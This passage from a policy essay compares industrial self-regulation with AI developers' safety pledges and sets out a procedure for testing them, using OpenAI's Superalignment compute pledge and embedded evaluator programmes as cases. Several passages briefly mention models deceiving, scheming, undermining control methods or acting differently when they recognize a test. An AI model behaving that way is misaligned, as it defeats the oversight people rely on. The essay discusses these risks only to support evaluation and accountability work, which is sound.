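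It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American operator has been a member since INPO began, according to a document the NRC published, so economists can't compare members with non-members. The NRC was also inspecting the same plants throughout. The case that INPO worked therefore rests on interviews, the improvement over time and episodes such as Peach Bottom. This is weaker evidence than economists have that Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution.

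INPO also kept its reports secret, which may have encouraged frankness but left the public less informed. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1982 the NRC also cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work, though by 1991 GAO had found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of going easy on some plants and questioned its impartiality because the industry pays for it. Even Ellis said in a presentation that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient".

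### Whether a code changes what programmers decide

Responsible Care and INPO were for companies, but professional societies also write codes for individuals, hoping that engineers who read them will make better decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018).

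Researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of dilemmas at work, on subjects including collecting users' data, code quality and honesty towards customers. They told some participants to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics when answering, while a control group hadn't seen it. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

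An experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect. Suppose the professionals were split evenly between the two groups and half of the control group chose the more ethical answer. Researchers would detect an increase to 77% from the code about four times in five, but would miss an increase to 60% more than four times in five.

Vignettes also leave out most of what makes such decisions hard. Nobody in the experiment had a deadline or a manager who wanted the product released, and it is easy to give a good answer on paper. This could have hidden an effect of the code, if most people would have answered well anyway. But a code that doesn't change people's answers to a vignette seems unlikely to change their decisions under pressure.

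The result is therefore evidence against the idea that a company can change its engineers' decisions just by showing them its principles. It is much weaker evidence about rules that assign work to particular people, such as Anthropic's requirements for ASL-3.

### What made self-regulation work

Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study of Responsible Care, has since described three features that effective programmes share. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, lists them as pressure from governments or campaigners to discipline members, clear and impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. The White House accord gives AI developers a forum, but they fall much further short of INPO on outside pressure and impartial checks.

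| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 160 companies in 1996, with a third of chemical plants | Every American operator | Six signatories of the White House accord |
| Who checked | Mainly the members themselves | INPO staff and people from other operators | Company staff, plus outside evaluators at some companies |
| Who could punish a bad result | The trade body, which never expelled anyone for it | The NRC and the insurer | States, through fines and lawsuits |
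| Competition between members | Yes | Limited by regulation | Intense |

Outside checks are becoming more common in AI, but the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests that how they are designed matters more than whether they exist. The audits in the White House accord could be close to certifications of a company's management system. METR's reviews of Anthropic are more like INPO's inspections of nuclear plants, because the reviewers asked how dangerous the models were, but nobody has to act on a bad review.

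King and Lenox concluded that "informed outsiders" may need the power to impose penalties. AI developers have no equivalent of the insurer that saw INPO's grades, and neither the accord nor the new state laws give any agency power like the NRC's to shut an operation down. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could lead to court-ordered changes, but the state filed it four months after the Hugging Face attack. Without a strong regulator, a voluntary code can also do harm by taking the place of law. The oil spill commission cites American electricity companies that opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan instead. The EPA held off on regulating, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

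The hardest condition for AI developers to meet is probably limited competition. Regulation protected nuclear operators from much of it, so they could lend each other experts and wait while a weak plant recovered. AI developers don't have that protection. They also guard their methods closely and are unlikely to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks inspecting their training runs. The oil spill commission expected trade secrets to cause a similar problem for oil companies.

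AI developers share a reputation to some extent, as Russell recognized. But a disaster at one developer might send its customers to another, so developers depend less obviously on each other's safety than nuclear operators did. Legislators could strengthen their common interest in safety by making them share liability for catastrophes.

There are even fewer frontier AI developers than there were nuclear operators, so they can agree on rules and watch each other more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could. But outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the rules were working. Economists could judge Responsible Care because the law required plants to report their emissions every year, whether or not their owners had joined. No law yet produces a comparable annual measure of how safely each AI company develops its models.

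## How to test whether a pledge changed engineering work

Without such a measure, an outsider has to test pledges one at a time, using whatever evidence is public. A company can keep a pledge without doing anything differently, or break one that still affected what it did. If a company promises to hire 20 safety engineers and hires 12, when it would otherwise have hired 5, it has broken its pledge but has seven more people working on safety. If it had already budgeted for all 20, hiring them would keep the pledge without changing its plans.

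### A procedure for outsiders

1. Rewrite the pledge as claims that could turn out false. A promise to take security seriously yields none. A promise to test every model before release yields one for each model. If the wording allows several readings, write a claim for each, including the one that is kindest to the company.
2. Before looking at the evidence, write down what would count as a negative result.
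3. Save a dated copy of the pledge and log every later edit.
4. Estimate what the company would have done without the pledge, from its own earlier conduct and from rivals that promised nothing similar.
5. Find a decision in which keeping the pledge would have cost the company money or time, and see what it chose.
6. Look for traces in the work itself: staff, computing power, delayed releases, limits on who can use a model, and tests that finished before launch.

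The log should include any document that might quietly replace a pledge. Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators a year later. The older document describes OpenAI working with outside parties to test its models and safeguards, while in the newer one OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". Someone who tracked only the older document would have seen no edit.

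A simple calculation is often the best available way to estimate what a company would have done without its pledge. Suppose a company tested its models for an average of 10 days before launch in the year before its pledge, and 25 days in the year after. A rival with no such pledge went from 8 days to 18. The company added 15 days and the rival added 10, so the estimated effect of the pledge is 5 days. This assumes that without the pledge, both companies would have added the same number of days. The estimate is too low if the rival was copying the pledge, and too high if the company had already planned to test more when it signed.

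Finding no evidence that a company did the work it promised means little when the evidence would probably have stayed private. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the company did or didn't do the work, and finds no trace of it. If such work leaves public traces 90% of the time, the probability that the company did it falls to about 9%. If it leaves traces only 30% of the time, which may be closer to the truth for computing budgets, the probability falls only to about 41%. Outsiders would do better to define a negative result as something they could find, such as a refused request, a test dated after the launch, or a safeguard the company had finished before making the pledge.

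### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it, and OpenAI hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company put its commitment at "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

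With a number and a date, this looks like one of the easiest safety pledges to test. It still leaves three things open.

"Secured to date" limits the base to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which could include chips it had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI kept acquiring computing power, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total. If the total tripled, 20% of the 2023 base would be less than 7% of it. Some readers took the promise to be larger. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", and the South China Morning Post described the base as the computing power OpenAI had secured "over the next four years".

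It is also unclear who was to receive the computing power. In its opening paragraph, OpenAI promises it to "this effort", just after introducing the new team. Further down, OpenAI promises it to the problem as a whole and expects "many teams to contribute".

OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the 20% over four years. A person familiar with the team's work said that even the team never found out, and suggested three possibilities (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). In the table, 100% means all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, running for one year.

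| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | Total due by July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20% | 80% |
| 5% every year for four years | 5% | 20% |
| 1–2% a year for three years, and the rest in the fourth | 1–2% | 20% |

A first-year share well below 20% would be a negative result on the first reading, but almost nothing that happened in the first year could count as a negative result on the third.

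Staff numbers are a poor test of this pledge. OpenAI already had an alignment team under Leike, and most of its members moved to the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Computing power is a better test, because OpenAI couldn't train or run its products on chips the team was using.

### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received much less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reset every quarter.

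OpenAI's researchers could also ask for extra capacity between budget meetings. The procedure looks for decisions on requests like these, because managers had to choose between the team and another use of the same chips. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down, though its allocation was far below 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's questions.

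In Farrow and Marantz's April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, people close to the team said it had received about 1–2% of compute, often on older chips, according to a summary in gentic.news' *New Yorker Exposes OpenAI's 'Merge & Assist' Clause, Internal Safety Conflicts* (2026). If that was a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time, and the total had tripled since July 2023, the team was getting 3–6% of the original base. That would roughly satisfy the reading of the pledge as 5% a year, but fall far short of 20%.

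The team lasted just over ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing, "We need to keep elevating our safety work". They said OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was developing more than theoretical ways of making future ones safe. They don't mention the 20% in the reply that Kahn quotes.

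### The verdict on the 20% pledge

OpenAI didn't keep the pledge as most people would have understood it. For ten months, the team launched with the pledge got only a small fraction of the promised computing power, and managers refused its requests for more. The six sources were anonymous, but Leike supported part of their account under his own name, and OpenAI gave Kahn no figure of its own.

It is harder to say that OpenAI broke the pledge under every interpretation. The four years don't end until July 2027, and work by other teams would count if OpenAI had promised the computing power for the problem rather than for the team. But a company using that defence should be able to produce a schedule for the later years. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one, and it closed the team it had called its "chief basic research bet".

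The evidence doesn't settle whether the pledge changed anything. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but Leike's old team might have done the same work without the pledge. The team might also have received even less computing power if OpenAI hadn't made the pledge. To estimate the effect, an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI used for alignment before July 2023, and how much a similar rival used over the same period. The nearest public figure from a rival, Anthropic's estimate of 6% for safety work, dates from three years later.

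Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortages began, and the timing bears on OpenAI's motives. Five said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned. One said the team had been short from the start. Both accounts may be right. If the team was short from its first budget, the promise probably never reached the people who allocated chips, as one would expect if OpenAI hadn't planned to keep it. If the shortages came later, the promise had depended on Sutskever, who the sources said was the only team member with enough influence to argue for its share of chips.

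In either case, OpenAI had already benefited from the announcement. OpenAI ended it by telling machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment, "this is your time to make the switch!" Anyone who joined because of the 20% was relying on computing power that the team didn't get, so the charge of reputational cover is fair here, whatever OpenAI's leaders intended in July 2023.

### Which evidence deserves most weight

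The case against OpenAI rests mainly on leaks, which rank between the best and the worst evidence an outsider can have. The table ranks five kinds of evidence, from best to worst, by how much they can show about what a company's engineers did.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with inside access | Internal records, systems and staff's explanations | The company sets the scope and can remove findings |
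| Sworn testimony | Particular decisions, from people who face penalties for lying | Witnesses answer only what lawyers ask |
| Leaks and staff accounts | Budgets, refusals and arguments that the company keeps private | Partial knowledge and personal grievances |
| Trackers of policy changes | Exactly what a company changed in its rules, and when | Nothing about whether staff follow the rules |
| Company reports | What the company is willing to say it did | The company chooses what to include |

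Trackers are more accurate than leaks because anyone can check them against the published text. They rank lower only because they deal with wording. METR, for instance, has compared several developers' published safety policies, most recently in December 2025. Such a comparison can show whether two companies made the same promise, but not whether either kept it.

Company reports are most useful when they name people who could contradict them. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5 it lists outside assessments of subjects including scheming, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work. A tester who had seen the model only after launch could say so.

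Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what a company can leave out of a public statement. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate as an estimate, but a reader could easily have assumed a much lower number.

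Named staff accounts deserve more weight than anonymous ones. Leike said openly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", as Fortune (2024) reported, and his reputation would have suffered if colleagues had shown he was wrong. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. The agreements that barred departing staff from criticizing OpenAI also let it take back their shares, though Altman said it had never done so. People who take that risk probably believe what they say. But accounts from six people around the same team, who have presumably talked to one another, are weaker evidence than accounts from six independent witnesses.

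Sworn testimony is rare and usually comes from a lawsuit about something else. In one such lawsuit, Zico Kolter testified that his committee had twice asked for delays, but the names of the models were not disclosed.

Outside evaluators come first because they can inspect records and then ask about them. Until recently, most tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons such tests fall short. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. No test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. By contrast, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some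 of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new vulnerabilities.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

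Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it uses this arrangement because some safety information could help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic lists computing power as one example of sensitive information, so an embedded evaluator could check a computing pledge like OpenAI's 20%, which the public can't. Anthropic also writes that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

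Removing evidence does less harm when readers know about it. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had made it remove anything, and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It used that right to report that most of its best evidence had been removed, and added a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still had to take METR's word for its conclusions, but they knew how much evidence they weren't seeing. Companies don't always need to remove so much. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from the cases it noted.

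Evaluators need more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that their expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Repeatable tests are especially useful for judging pledges, because an evaluator can run the same test before and after a promise and measure the change.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, in response to Amodei's essay, Altman called employee-like access for independent evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication.

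The programme began on 16 November with four organizations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

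Altman's promise can be tested the same way as the 20% pledge. The testable claim is that an assessor can see and ask roughly what an ordinary employee can. The evidence in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) suggests that this isn't yet true. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which gives a worried employee good reason not to make contact.

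OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the promise of 12 September. This is only a first phase, so OpenAI could still keep its word. A second phase in which assessors can talk to whomever they like would be an obvious sign that it was doing so.

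Researchers who find a security flaw normally delay publishing it, because attackers could use the flaw before anyone fixes it. But publishing a finding that a company has broken a promise doesn't help attackers, and delaying it mostly protects the company. Companies and evaluators could agree that a company gets time to repair flaws but has no right to hold back findings about compliance.

### The cross-testing deal that fell through

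Rival developers could also inspect each other. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models before OpenAI's run of security incidents in 2026, but the deal fell through.

A rival has the skill and a strong motive to find faults in a frontier model, but it also has reasons to exaggerate them or to use the tests to learn how the model works. If two companies test each other, both might instead be lenient, since each would expect retaliation for a harsh report. Publishing the tests and the full results would help reduce both exaggeration and leniency.

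Developers have continued to discuss the idea since the deal ended. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that the leading American developers and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" let rivals test their models before release, Rubio-Licht reports. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have separately discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release. Competition law may be an obstacle, and Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow exemption that would let competitors talk about safety.

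Cross-testing would be of limited use for judging pledges. Anthropic's engineers could have found out whether an OpenAI model resisted jailbreaks, but not how many chips the Superalignment team had or whether managers refused its requests.

### Secrecy, small numbers and safe promises

Companies could reduce the secrecy without revealing much to competitors. Each quarter, OpenAI could have published the percentage of its July 2023 compute base that went to alignment without revealing how many chips it owned. Anthropic's 6% figure is a disclosure of that kind. OpenAI's restructuring agreements require it to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. In September, Not For Private Gain asked it to include specific figures for the staff, money and technology it gives the Safety and Security Committee, so that outsiders could track them from year to year.

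The small number of developers is a harder problem to solve. Suppose one of six companies makes a pledge, and its testing then improves more than anyone else's. Even if the pledge had no effect and the companies were otherwise alike, there would be a one in six chance of this result. If three of the six made the pledge, the chance of those three taking the top three places by luck would be one in 20. These are the clearest results possible with six companies, and real ones would probably be messier. Studies of Responsible Care could detect much smaller effects because they covered thousands of plants. With so few AI developers, evidence that a particular pledge had an effect has to come mostly from the details of individual decisions.

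Companies also prefer to promise things they already mean to do. Wang and colleagues suspected this of the first companies to sign the 2023 commitments. Suppose a company makes ten pledges and keeps eight, but would have done seven of the eight anyway. Its 80% record looks good, but the pledges changed its conduct in only one case. An outsider can partly correct for this by looking for evidence of plans that predate the announcement, such as job advertisements, budgets or product schedules, and giving little credit for promises that match them. OpenAI's 20% pledge is more informative than most because keeping it would have required the company to give up chips that its other teams wanted.
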